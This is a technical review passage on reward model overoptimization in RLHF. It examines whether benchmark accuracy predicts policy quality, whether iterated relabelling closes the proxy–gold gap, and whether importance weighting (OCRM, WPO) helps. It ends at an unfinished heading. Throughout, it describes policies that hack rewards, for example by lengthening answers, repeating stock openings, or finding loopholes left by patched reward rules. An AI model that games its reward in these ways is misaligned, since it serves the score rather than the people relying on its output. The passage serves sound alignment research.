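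The clearest evidence that accuracy predicts policy quality also comes from a method in which the reward model never scores a changed policy's outputs. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had nine reward models label responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained a copy of that model on each set of labels with DPO. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes on them and three untrained models. Of the measures they calculated on an earlier set of human votes, which covered responses from 20 other models, pairwise accuracy best predicted the policies' ratings.

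A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category, such as maths or coding, predicted the policies' ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suspect this is because a policy can exploit any weak area. However, four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the model they started from, and Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may depend on other properties of the reward model.

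*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The two scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, rewards rose steadily with both, but a Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B and got much worse when trained with RRM-32B. The difference seemed to come from the reasons the reward models gave. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's rested on a reason that did not match the reference explanation, such as praising an answer for its bulleted list when it was better because it was kinder.

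Across seven reward models, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's average score, depending on the benchmark. The share of pairs with both the right verdict and the right reason had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B, the only model whose trained policy collapsed, and its accuracy did not predict the collapse. Without RRM-32B, the paper's figures give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure, so accuracy was a reasonable guide to the differences among the other six policies.

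*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar case, in which training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable. The paper concludes that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score does not necessarily produce a better policy.

### What to measure besides average accuracy

Average accuracy gives little weight to the responses that optimization will favour. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) simulates a reward model that reverses the order of the best responses and ranks everything else correctly. Reversing the top tenth would lower pairwise accuracy by only one percentage point, since 1% of pairs have both responses in that tenth. In the simulations, policies trained on scores with errors among the best responses looked acceptable near the starting policy but became much worse further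 from it. The paper's theory suggests that ranking the best responses correctly is enough to guide training well.

Whether a reward model overrates or underrates responses also affects the trained policy. Suppose 90% of a policy's responses are ordinary, with a true quality of 0 and a score of 0, and 10% have an unusual style. In the first case, the style has a true quality of 1 but the reward model scores it −1. In the second, its true quality is −1 but the reward model scores it 1. Both reward models misrank the 18% of pairs that contain one response of each kind. Strong optimization removes the style in the first case, which lowers average quality from 0.1 to 0. In the second case, it makes every response use the style, which lowers average quality from −0.1 to −1. Neither accuracy nor Kim and colleagues' $\gamma$, which uses absolute differences, distinguishes overrating from underrating.

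An experimenter can check for both problems with few labels. For example, the policy writes 64 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the reward model scores them all. Only the highest-scoring response and one random response per prompt need gold rewards, 2,000 in total. If the highest-scoring response is overrated by more than the random one on average, selection is favouring the reward model's errors. With human labellers, the experimenter can ask which of the two responses they prefer and compare the answers with the Bradley–Terry prediction from the scores. If the predicted preference rate for the highest-scoring response is 90% but labellers prefer it only 60% of the time, the scores at the top are too high. Gui and colleagues use a similar audit of the highest scores, with held-out labelled outcomes, to decide how many candidates best-of-n can safely use.

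Reward variance can be computed from the same 64,000 scores without labels. It is useful only alongside the other two measures, because a reward model that strongly favours the wrong responses also has high variance. All three depend on the policy, so a developer would have to measure them again on later checkpoints, whereas a public benchmark score stays the same throughout training.

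## Does retraining on newly labelled policy samples close the gap?

Retraining reward models on new labels can show whether restoring their accuracy on the current policy's responses closes the proxy–gold gap, which comparing reward models before training cannot. Many developers retrain in rounds as their policy changes, a cycle known as iterated RLHF. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulates this cycle to study how overoptimization changes between rounds.

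### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

The models were small. The policy was Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public test bed for simulated RLHF. Each round had three steps:

1. The policy from the end of the previous round writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labels the pairs.
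2. A new proxy reward model, which starts from the same pretrained network every time, trains on labelled pairs.
3. PPO trains a policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty is very weak ($\beta = 0.0001$), which leaves plenty of room for overoptimization.

In the first round the starting policy writes the responses, so that round is ordinary RLHF. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and scored responses to 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps. They used eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four. They also varied three design choices:

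| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Data for the reward model | The newest 1,000 pairs; all pairs so far; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward for the policy | The newest reward model; the average or the minimum of all reward models so far; one model with averaged parameters |
| Policy at the start of a round | The original starting policy; the last round's final policy; a blend of the last round's first and final policies |

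In the first round, gold reward collapsed below zero after the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the initial policy kept a positive gold reward even at high divergence, under every data option. The gap narrowed over successive rounds, but improvement levelled off after about three, and every design still showed a little overoptimization after four.

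Training the reward model on all pairs collected so far gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Combining several reward models did not match this with 70-million-parameter proxies, but taking their average or minimum score came close by the fourth round with 160-million-parameter proxies.

Other work also finds that later rounds add less. In *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), three rounds of DPO raised a chat model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test, from 33.4% to 40.0%, then 42.2%, then 42.4%. But the paper's own training method reached 41.4%, 43.5% and 46.6% in its three rounds, so a plateau can come from the training method as well as from the labels.

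### Comparing distributions of scores

Pairwise accuracy on each round's samples would show directly whether retraining had restored the reward model's accuracy. Wolf and colleagues measured something else, the difference between the distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled both rewards to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[\kappa(r,r')]+\mathbb{E}[\kappa(q,q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(r,q)].$$

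Here $r$ and $r'$ are proxy scores of two responses, $q$ and $q'$ are gold scores, and the kernel $\kappa$ is close to 1 for similar scores and close to 0 for very different ones. The MMD is zero if the two distributions match. Unlike a comparison of averages, it can detect that one reward gives many more extreme scores than the other.

In every round, the MMD fell at first and then rose at high KL divergence, rising most rapidly in the first round. The distribution-shift explanation fits this pattern in the later rounds, because the newest labels come from the policy at the end of the previous round. A restarted policy therefore moves towards the labelled responses and then past them.

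However, the MMD compares two collections of scores without matching them by response. If the gold scores were distributed symmetrically around zero, a proxy that reversed the sign of every score would rank every pair wrongly and still have an MMD of zero. Rescaling at each checkpoint would also hide the proxy–gold gap, as noted earlier. A rising MMD is therefore a warning sign, but the reward model can be inaccurate even when the MMD is low.

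### Labels in the right place, or more labels?

When the reward model trains on all pairs so far, it has 4,000 by the fourth round instead of 1,000. Some of the benefit could come from the larger number alone. Three comparisons within the study help to separate the number of labels from their source:

| Comparison | Labelled pairs | Main difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest pairs only, round 1 against round 4 | 1,000 against 1,000 | Which policy wrote the responses | The collapse disappears |
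| Newest pairs against a mixed sample, round 4 | 1,000 against 1,000 | One policy or several | The mixed sample does slightly better |
| Mixed sample against all pairs, round 4 | 1,000 against 4,000 | Number of labels | All pairs do better |

The first comparison is the best evidence here that the source of the labels matters, because the reward model has no more data in round four than in round one, but this setting has only four seeds. The second comparison suggests that older labels remain useful, which makes sense if the policy restarts each round and produces the same kinds of responses again along the way.

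The study has no control reward model trained on 4,000 pairs from the starting policy, so it cannot show how much better four small rounds of labelling are than one large one.

More labels should help even when they all come from the right policy. If the normal errors in the earlier best-of-100 example come only from a shortage of labels, so that four times as many labels halve their spread, then quadrupling the labels shrinks the gap from 1.13 points to 0.33. Retraining on an equally small new dataset each round leaves the gap at 1.13 points, however fresh the labels are, because it replaces the old errors with new ones of the same size.

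An earlier experiment with human labellers did control for the number of labels. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on the first of their three datasets, about 44,000 comparisons collected before reinforcement learning. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, drawn evenly from all three datasets, which included responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second, an advantage that extra data cannot explain. But the prompts differed between the two runs, and a preference for one policy does not measure how far the proxy–gold gap had closed.

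Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain in theory why labels on current responses go further. For DPO, the number of labels needed to come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows in proportion to

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ with labels from the starting policy},\qquad C\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ with labels from each new policy},$$

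where $C$ measures how poorly the sampling policy may cover the best policy's responses. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factors multiplying $C$ are 100 and 2.3, leaving constants aside. Each update brings the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more of the responses that matter. But the result requires a correctly specified model and batches above a minimum size that depends on $C$. Batches of 1,000 pairs may be too small for this, which could be one reason why keeping the old labels helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

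### How often to retrain

Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit of repeated retraining from the curves they had fitted to single runs. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and let $a$ and $b$ be constants from those curves. If the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is

$$R=d\,\big(a-b\log d+b\log k\big).$$

Compared with one round, two rounds add $0.69\,bd$, three add $1.10\,bd$ and four add $1.39\,bd$, so each extra round adds less. Retraining also doesn't change the term with $a$, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the errors that come from selecting on a noisy score. The formula therefore predicts both the shrinking improvements and the remaining gap that Wolf and colleagues later found. However, it assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, which was the worst-performing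 option in their experiments.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran the largest recent comparison of retraining schedules. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and replaced human labellers with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The offline method used only labels for responses from the starting policy. The periodic method switched to responses from a newly trained policy after every 25,600 labels, and the online method updated both the policy and its own reward model after every 64 labels.

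For the same number of labels, the periodic and online methods produced better policies than the offline one. The best version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline result with 200,000. This improvement can't be attributed to fresh responses alone, because that version also chose the pairs on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most. Asghari and colleagues state that the benefit grows as the interval shrinks, but they tested only one periodic interval. The online method also adjusted the existing policy, while the periodic one trained a new policy each time.

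Constant relabelling alone did not prevent a collapse. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods "tank" after some number of batches. They avoided this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that sets how strongly the policy reinforces a response, without changing the labelling procedure. Outdated labels were therefore probably not the main cause, although the paper does not report the reward model's accuracy during those collapses.

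In another experiment, updating the reward model at every step did prevent a collapse. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained small policies on maths problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that was given the reference answer. A Llama policy's average score on five maths tests fell from 38.5% to 24.8% when the reward model was fixed, but rose to 42.7% when it was updated at every step. In a similar run with a Qwen policy, the average reward from the fixed reward model jumped to nearly 1 as test accuracy collapsed, while the average from the updated one stayed around 0.5.

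*Cooper* updated its reward model on pairs of answers, each made up of a correct answer from the policy, confirmed by a program, and a wrong version of it written by an assistant model. The reward model learned to resist exploits without training on the wrong answers it had scored too highly. Its accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout, so the benchmark did not measure whatever had changed. The updates may have corrected errors on the policy's responses, or changed the scores too often for the policy to learn to rely on one exploit. A run with the same number of extra pairs from the starting policy would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

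Updates may not need to be that frequent. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varied how many times the policy changes before it writes new responses for training. According to *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026), which adopts the same approach for protein design, generating new responses occasionally worked as well as doing so constantly. However, this finding concerns new responses, not a retrained reward model. Frequent retraining can even do harm. In experiments without new labels, Ackermann and colleagues got better results with longer intervals between retrainings, possibly because PPO's estimate of future reward needs time to adjust to each new reward model.

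### Policies that do not recover

Restarting from the starting policy each round discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues tested continuing from the previous round's final policy instead, and this gave the worst results. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted policies improved every round with the same method of sampling labels. Blending the previous round's first and final policies worked better than continuing, but the most heavily overoptimized runs still did not recover.

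Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the policy sometimes writes, so a policy that almost always repeats one kind of answer rarely discovers a better one. The labels also become less informative, because both responses in a pair are nearly the same. Such a policy may stay bad even if the new reward model is accurate, so its failure to recover is weak evidence against the distribution-shift explanation.

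Better-chosen comparisons can help. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses an algorithm that seeks out options whose value is uncertain and compares two samples from the current policy. Suppose option A has a true reward of 1, and options B and C have a reward of 0. If the first comparison leaves out A, the algorithm may keep comparing B with C, which gives no information about A. The paper proves that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far from the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of possible scores divided by $\beta$. If that ratio is 10, this lasts about 11,000 rounds.

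Comparing every new response with one from the starting policy produces labels that carry little information once the current policy nearly always wins. Li and Yan propose instead comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy.

*PILAF* (2025) tested recovery by starting online DPO from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. With ordinary sampling, the KL divergence rose quickly while reward gains shrank. With the paper's own rule for choosing which responses to label, the policy was unstable at first but ended with a higher reward and a much lower divergence. This policy may have been less badly damaged than the ones Wolf and colleagues failed to rescue.

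### Why retraining can chase the policy

A retrained reward model is accurate on responses like those it was trained on, but the next round of optimization moves the policy again. In the straight-line example, the best slope is 1 when the responses centre on 0.5, and −1 when they centre on 1.5. If the centre moves by the full value of the slope between refits, it goes from 0.5 to 1.5, then back to 0.5 after retraining, and the cycle repeats forever, even though each refit is the best possible straight line. If the centre moves by only a quarter of the slope, it goes from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94, and mean quality rises from 0.67 to 0.85, 0.90 and 0.91. Frequent retraining helps here because the policy moves less between refits.

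Wolf and colleagues describe the general problem using performative prediction, a theory of models that change the data they later have to predict. A reward model is "performatively stable" if optimizing a policy against it, labelling the policy's responses and retraining on them produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge to such a model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. PPO generally violates the last condition, because a slight change in scores can lead to a very different policy.

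In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) saw a retrained reward model fail in a new way. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score kept rising, while the policy's score on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the replies began with "Okay".

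They then used a language model to list the policy's bad habits and built about 15,000 new pairs from training responses. Each pair set a high-scoring reply with none of these habits against a reply with at least one. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so. Another policy trained against this model also improved on MindEval and then got worse, with mostly different bad habits. The reward model's accuracy on its test set had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

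This was a harsher test than ordinary relabelling because nobody asked psychologists to judge the new pairs. The preferred replies also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new model could inherit any errors that were not on the list. The reward model was also retrained only once, whereas the gap in Wolf and colleagues' study continued to shrink after the second round.

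Repeatedly correcting only known exploits can leave their cause in place. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes 100 rounds of patching written reward rules in five simulated environments. The best scores levelled off early, but the number of loopholes kept growing because many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit and left its mechanism intact. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and a reward model trained together may settle on a form of exploitation that is harder to see.

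A repaired reward may also fail when policies are optimized against it more than they were during the repair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used repaired rewards to train new policies from scratch in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The policies did nearly as well as possible in all three, but in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

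## Can old labels be reweighted to fit the current policy?

Retraining on new labels takes time and money in every round. Importance weighting, a standard statistical correction for covariate shift, uses only the labels a developer already has. It refits the reward model to the old pairs, but gives a pair more weight if the current policy is more likely than the starting policy to write its two responses. In 2025, Ackermann and colleagues used this idea in a training method called Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). OCRM is meant to correct the inconsistency described earlier, in which even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses lead to the wrong reward model for a later policy.

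### The procedure

1. The starting policy writes pairs of responses, and labellers judge each pair once.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these pairs in the usual way.
3. PPO trains the policy against the reward model, using 100,000 sampled responses in the language-model experiments.
4. The developer computes the probability of every old response under the starting policy and under the current one, and works out a weight for each pair.
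5. The developer trains a new reward model on the same pairs and labels, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.
6. The current policy becomes the new reference for the KL penalty. The developer also resets the optimizer and PPO's value function, which estimates how much reward to expect, because both had adapted to the old reward model. Training then returns to step 3.

Three rounds therefore involve three stretches of PPO and two reweighted reward models. The new reward model should be most accurate near the current policy, so the reference for the KL penalty moves to keep the policy there.

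The weight of a pair is the product of two probability ratios:

$$w=\frac{\pi_t(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_t(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}.$$

The probability of the prompt and the probability that labellers prefer $y_c$ are the same under both policies, so they cancel out.

Suppose the current policy is 20 times as likely as the starting policy to write the chosen response, but only 0.135 times as likely to write the rejected one. The pair's weight is the product of these ratios, about 2.7. If the reward model scores the rejected response two points above the chosen one, the pair adds 5.8 to the summed loss instead of 2.13. If both responses were instead one-fifth as likely under the current policy, the weight would be 0.04 and the same mistake would add only 0.09. The weighted loss averaged over the starting policy's pairs equals the unweighted loss averaged over the current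 policy's pairs, so minimising it should give a reward model suited to the current policy.

### What the error bound requires

Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the weighted loss on $N$ labelled pairs, and $\theta^*$ the best possible parameters for the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\tilde\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\theta^*)\;\le\;4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W\,C_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

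$W$ is the largest weight any pair can have, and $C_\ell$ is the largest loss on a single pair. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well reward models of this kind can fit random noise in $N$ pairs. Both terms on the right shrink to zero as $N$ grows, even if the reward model is misspecified. Ordinary training has no such guarantee once the policy has changed.

However, both terms are proportional to $W$, and the second shrinks only with the square root of $N$. Weights ten times as large therefore require a hundred times as many labels to keep that term the same. With the 278,496 pairs used in the summarisation experiments, and scores within five points of zero, the second term at 95% confidence is about 0.05 for $W=1$ and 0.72 for $W=14$. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69, so at $W=14$ the bound cannot guarantee that a trained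 reward model does any better. Weights can be much larger than 14. If the current policy makes some responses 20 times as likely, a pair of them has a weight of 400.

The theorem covers only the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues note that correcting it does not ensure that training finds the best policy.

### Why long responses make the weights explode

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small per-token differences compound. If the current policy makes every token of two 100-token responses 5% more likely, the pair's weight is about 17,000. If it makes every token 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A few pairs can therefore outweigh the rest of the dataset.

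Effective sample size measures this loss of data as the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an equally precise average. If the logarithm of the ratio for each response follows a normal distribution across the starting policy's responses, the effective share of the dataset is $e^{-4d}$, where $d$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting policy. The policies in these experiments moved tens of nats, but the effective size of a dataset of 278,496 pairs falls to about 5,100 at 1 nat, 93 at 2 nats and fewer than two at 3 nats.

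Ackermann and colleagues therefore weakened the weights in two ways. Relative weighting compares the current policy with a mixture that is 90% starting policy and 10% current policy, which limits the weight to 10. Flattening then raises the result to the power 0.001:

$$w'=\left(\frac{w}{0.9+0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}.$$

| Change in the pair's probability | Raw weight | Relative weight | After flattening |
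|---|---|---|---|
| Up by 1 nat, as in the example above | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.001 |
| Up by 20 nats | 490 million | 10 | 1.002 |
| Down by 20 nats | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 | 0.980 |
| Down by 100 nats | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.905 |

Flattening the ratios by raising them to the power 0.001 prevents extreme weights, but it also removes nearly all of the correction. Even a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times rarer keeps 90% of its influence. For the ideal KL-penalised policy, this flattening is equivalent to making $\beta$ a thousand times larger, so the reward model is fitted to a policy that has hardly moved from the starting point. The bound is small because the largest weight is close to 1, but it applies to this nearly unweighted loss, not to the loss on the current policy's responses.

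For chatbot answers of 106 tokens, the geometric mean of the token ratios requires an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009. The paper suggests that an exponent of 0.001 roughly gives this mean, but that is about nine times too small.

The earlier experiment with points in a plane used the raw weights, which do not compound there because a response has no tokens. The policy came close to the best possible one after three rounds. This shows that importance weighting can work, but the language-model experiments used a much weaker form of it.

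### Results on summaries and chat

The language-model experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the pairs and evaluate the final policies. The table gives the share of prompts on which this model scored the policy's response higher than the dataset's reference response.

| Policy and task | Starting policy | DPO | PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | Reward learning on policy | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
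|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, summaries | 17.8% ± 4.5 | 43.7% ± 0.7 | 62.9% ± 2.7 | 57.1% ± 9.7 | 71.4% ± 2.9 | 73.6% ± 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 72.8% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | – | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | – | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia-1B, chat | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 23.6% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
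| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 60.8% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

(Reward learning on policy retrains the reward model with pseudo-labels on the policy's own responses. The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds; the other rows have one seed each.)

OCRM beat PPO or GRPO in every row, by 9 to 28 points on summaries and about 3 points on chat after three rounds. On summaries, PPO and three rounds of OCRM both used 300,000 sampled responses, so more policy training does not explain the gain. The 28-point gain with Pythia-2.8B is probably due largely to a weak baseline. PPO did worse with that model than with the smaller Pythia-1B, and Ackermann and colleagues did not tune PPO's KL penalty for the larger model.

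OCRM also beat PPO when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts. Its win rate on summaries was 70.4% after three rounds, compared with 57.0% for PPO. In a separate run with the gold reward model, further rounds raised the win rate from 71.7% after three to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. OCRM took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for PPO, because computing the weights and refitting the reward model added 52 minutes for each new round. Its chat answers were also slightly less varied. Twenty answers to the same prompt fell into an average of 11.3 groups of similar meaning, compared with 11.9 for PPO.

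### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

OCRM changes several parts of training at once, so Ackermann and colleagues also tested some of the changes separately, using Pythia-1B and one seed on a summarization task.

| Method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO, resetting the value function and optimizer | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
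| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points that OCRM gained over PPO. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the differences between seeds in the main experiment, although the starting policy and the labels also varied between those seeds.

Those 4.2 points need not come from the weights. The paper has no run that refits the reward model on the same pairs with equal weights, and such a refit could help by itself. Ideally, each round multiplies the previous policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so three rounds with reward models $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ give

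$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1+r_2+r_3}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the policy that one round would produce with the average of the three reward models and a KL penalty a third as strong. Averaging cancels some of the errors the reward models don't share, with or without weighted pairs. But the three models learn from the same labels, so they probably share most of their errors.

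Varying the exponent also gave no sign that the weights matter. With two rounds and no relative weighting, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If the correction produced the gain, win rates should probably have shown some trend as it became 30 times stronger, unless noisier weights cancelled the benefit. Refitting the reward model more often should also have helped, but, as noted earlier, longer intervals worked better. The refitted reward models' accuracy would show whether the correction helped, but the paper does not report it for language models.

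In their 2026 paper, Ackermann and colleagues again moved the KL reference, this time without refitting the reward model. They used GRPO on the same summarisation task, with the same number of labelled pairs and the same gold reward model.

| Policy | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

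With both Pythia models, moving the reference alone did at least as well as three rounds of OCRM. The comparison is only suggestive, because the later experiments tuned the KL penalty and used a different algorithm. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, moving the reference did not help, whereas OCRM had gained 9 points over PPO, so refitting may have contributed to that gain. On AlpacaFarm, moving the reference made little difference to two small Qwen models and lowered the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter one from 52.8% to 49.2%.

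Moving the reference does more than loosen the penalty. In theory, $i$ rounds with the same reward model lead to the same policy as one round with a penalty of $\beta/i$. But with Pythia-1B, neither a weaker fixed penalty nor one that fell from $\beta$ to $\beta/2$, $\beta/3$ and so on matched the moving reference. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to long training between resets, which, as described earlier, lowers the reward model's loss on the policy's responses. If they are right, OCRM succeeds partly because the policy moves to responses that the original reward model judges more accurately.

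### When old and new responses barely overlap

Even with exact weights, reweighting works only if the old data contains responses like those the current policy writes. In the straight-line example, the best slope falls from 1 to 0 when the policy's responses move from between 0 and 1 to between 0.5 and 1.5. Only old pairs between 0.5 and 1 then have any weight, and they give a slope of about 0.5. The reweighted reward model is less overconfident, but it still scores the more formal response higher every time, so its accuracy on the current policy's pairs stays at 50%. Once the policy's responses lie between 1 and 2, every old pair has a weight of zero.

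Language models give every possible response some probability, which satisfies the formal overlap condition for importance weighting. But labellers may never have seen a style that the starting policy rarely produced, and reweighting existing labels cannot supply the missing ones. *Beyond IPS* (2026) uses similar weights in advertising systems to fit one reward model to an equal mixture of several candidate policies. Its weighted loss also covers the candidates only where the logged data have support.

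Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, use this limit to stop training. They apply the same product of ratios to DPO, so the weights affect the policy directly, without a separate reward model. They cap the weights instead of flattening them. The printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, but the text makes clear that it should take the smaller. The best cap in their summarisation experiments was about 2.7. The cap leaves low weights unchanged, so old pairs that the current policy would rarely write have almost no effect.

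As training went on, the old responses became less likely under the current policy, the average ratio fell, and the updates shrank. With a weak KL penalty, the weighted method stopped at a divergence of about 30 nats and its win rate held up. Ordinary DPO and most of the alternatives peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted policy's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. The weights reduced overoptimization largely by limiting how far the policy could move on data that no longer applied to it, and they did not supply accurate judgments of its new responses.

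### When the old probabilities are unknown

OCRM also needs the probability that the policy that generated the dataset assigned to each response. Developers who generated the pairs themselves can compute these probabilities, but public preference datasets often mix responses from many models, some of them closed. Ackermann and colleagues name this as a limitation.

Weighted preference optimization (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, avoids the problem by leaving out the denominator. It multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by the current policy's probabilities for its two responses. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues justify this with a thought experiment in which the current policy writes endless pairs and the developer keeps only those that already have a label. Each labelled pair would then appear in proportion to the product of its two probabilities.

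Without the denominator, WPO still gives too much influence to responses that the starting policy wrote often. Suppose the starting policy writes answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, while the current policy writes each half the time. WPO weights both answers by 0.5, so A keeps nine times the total influence of B. Weighting by the probability ratios instead, 0.56 for A and 5 for B, gives them equal influence. Ackermann and colleagues show that WPO's weights are correct only if the starting policy was equally likely to write every response.

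Zhou and colleagues also had to control extreme weights. They average the logarithm of the probability over the tokens in a response, so long responses do not automatically get tiny weights. They then adjust for the policy's confidence by dividing each token's probability by the average probability of a token that the policy would sample at that point:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<j})^2}\right).$$

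A typical response from the current policy gets a weight near 1, whether the prompt has one obvious answer or many possible ones.

WPO worked well on data from other models. Over five seeds, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% for a Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without the adjustment for confidence, the Mistral model reached only 22.0%. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, WPO beat DPO in three of the six settings and lost in the other three, including both chat settings, although they call the improvement consistent in their appendix.

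In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with WPO, the gain came mostly from weighting the rejected response. Using only its weight worked about as well as using both, while using only the chosen response's weight usually did worse than plain DPO. A correction for distribution shift should need both weights, so the main benefit may instead come from training the policy less to avoid responses it would hardly ever write. Zhou and colleagues also report that WPO does not fully close the gap to training on the policy's own responses.

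A developer can also learn the weights from data, without knowing any policy's probabilities. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) does this for Bradley–Terry reward models trained on preference data from mixed sources, to specialise them for a target dataset. A small set of newly labelled responses from the current policy could in principle serve as the target, but the developer would then have to pay for new labels again.

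## Can a reward model learn from policy samples that nobody has labelled?

Reweighting uses only the responses in the old dataset, but the policy generates thousands of new ones during training. These take almost no effort to collect, and they come from the same distribution as the responses that the reward model has to score. Several methods retrain the reward model on them without human labels. Most use pseudo-labels, which are preference labels assigned by a model rather than a person.

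### The circularity objection

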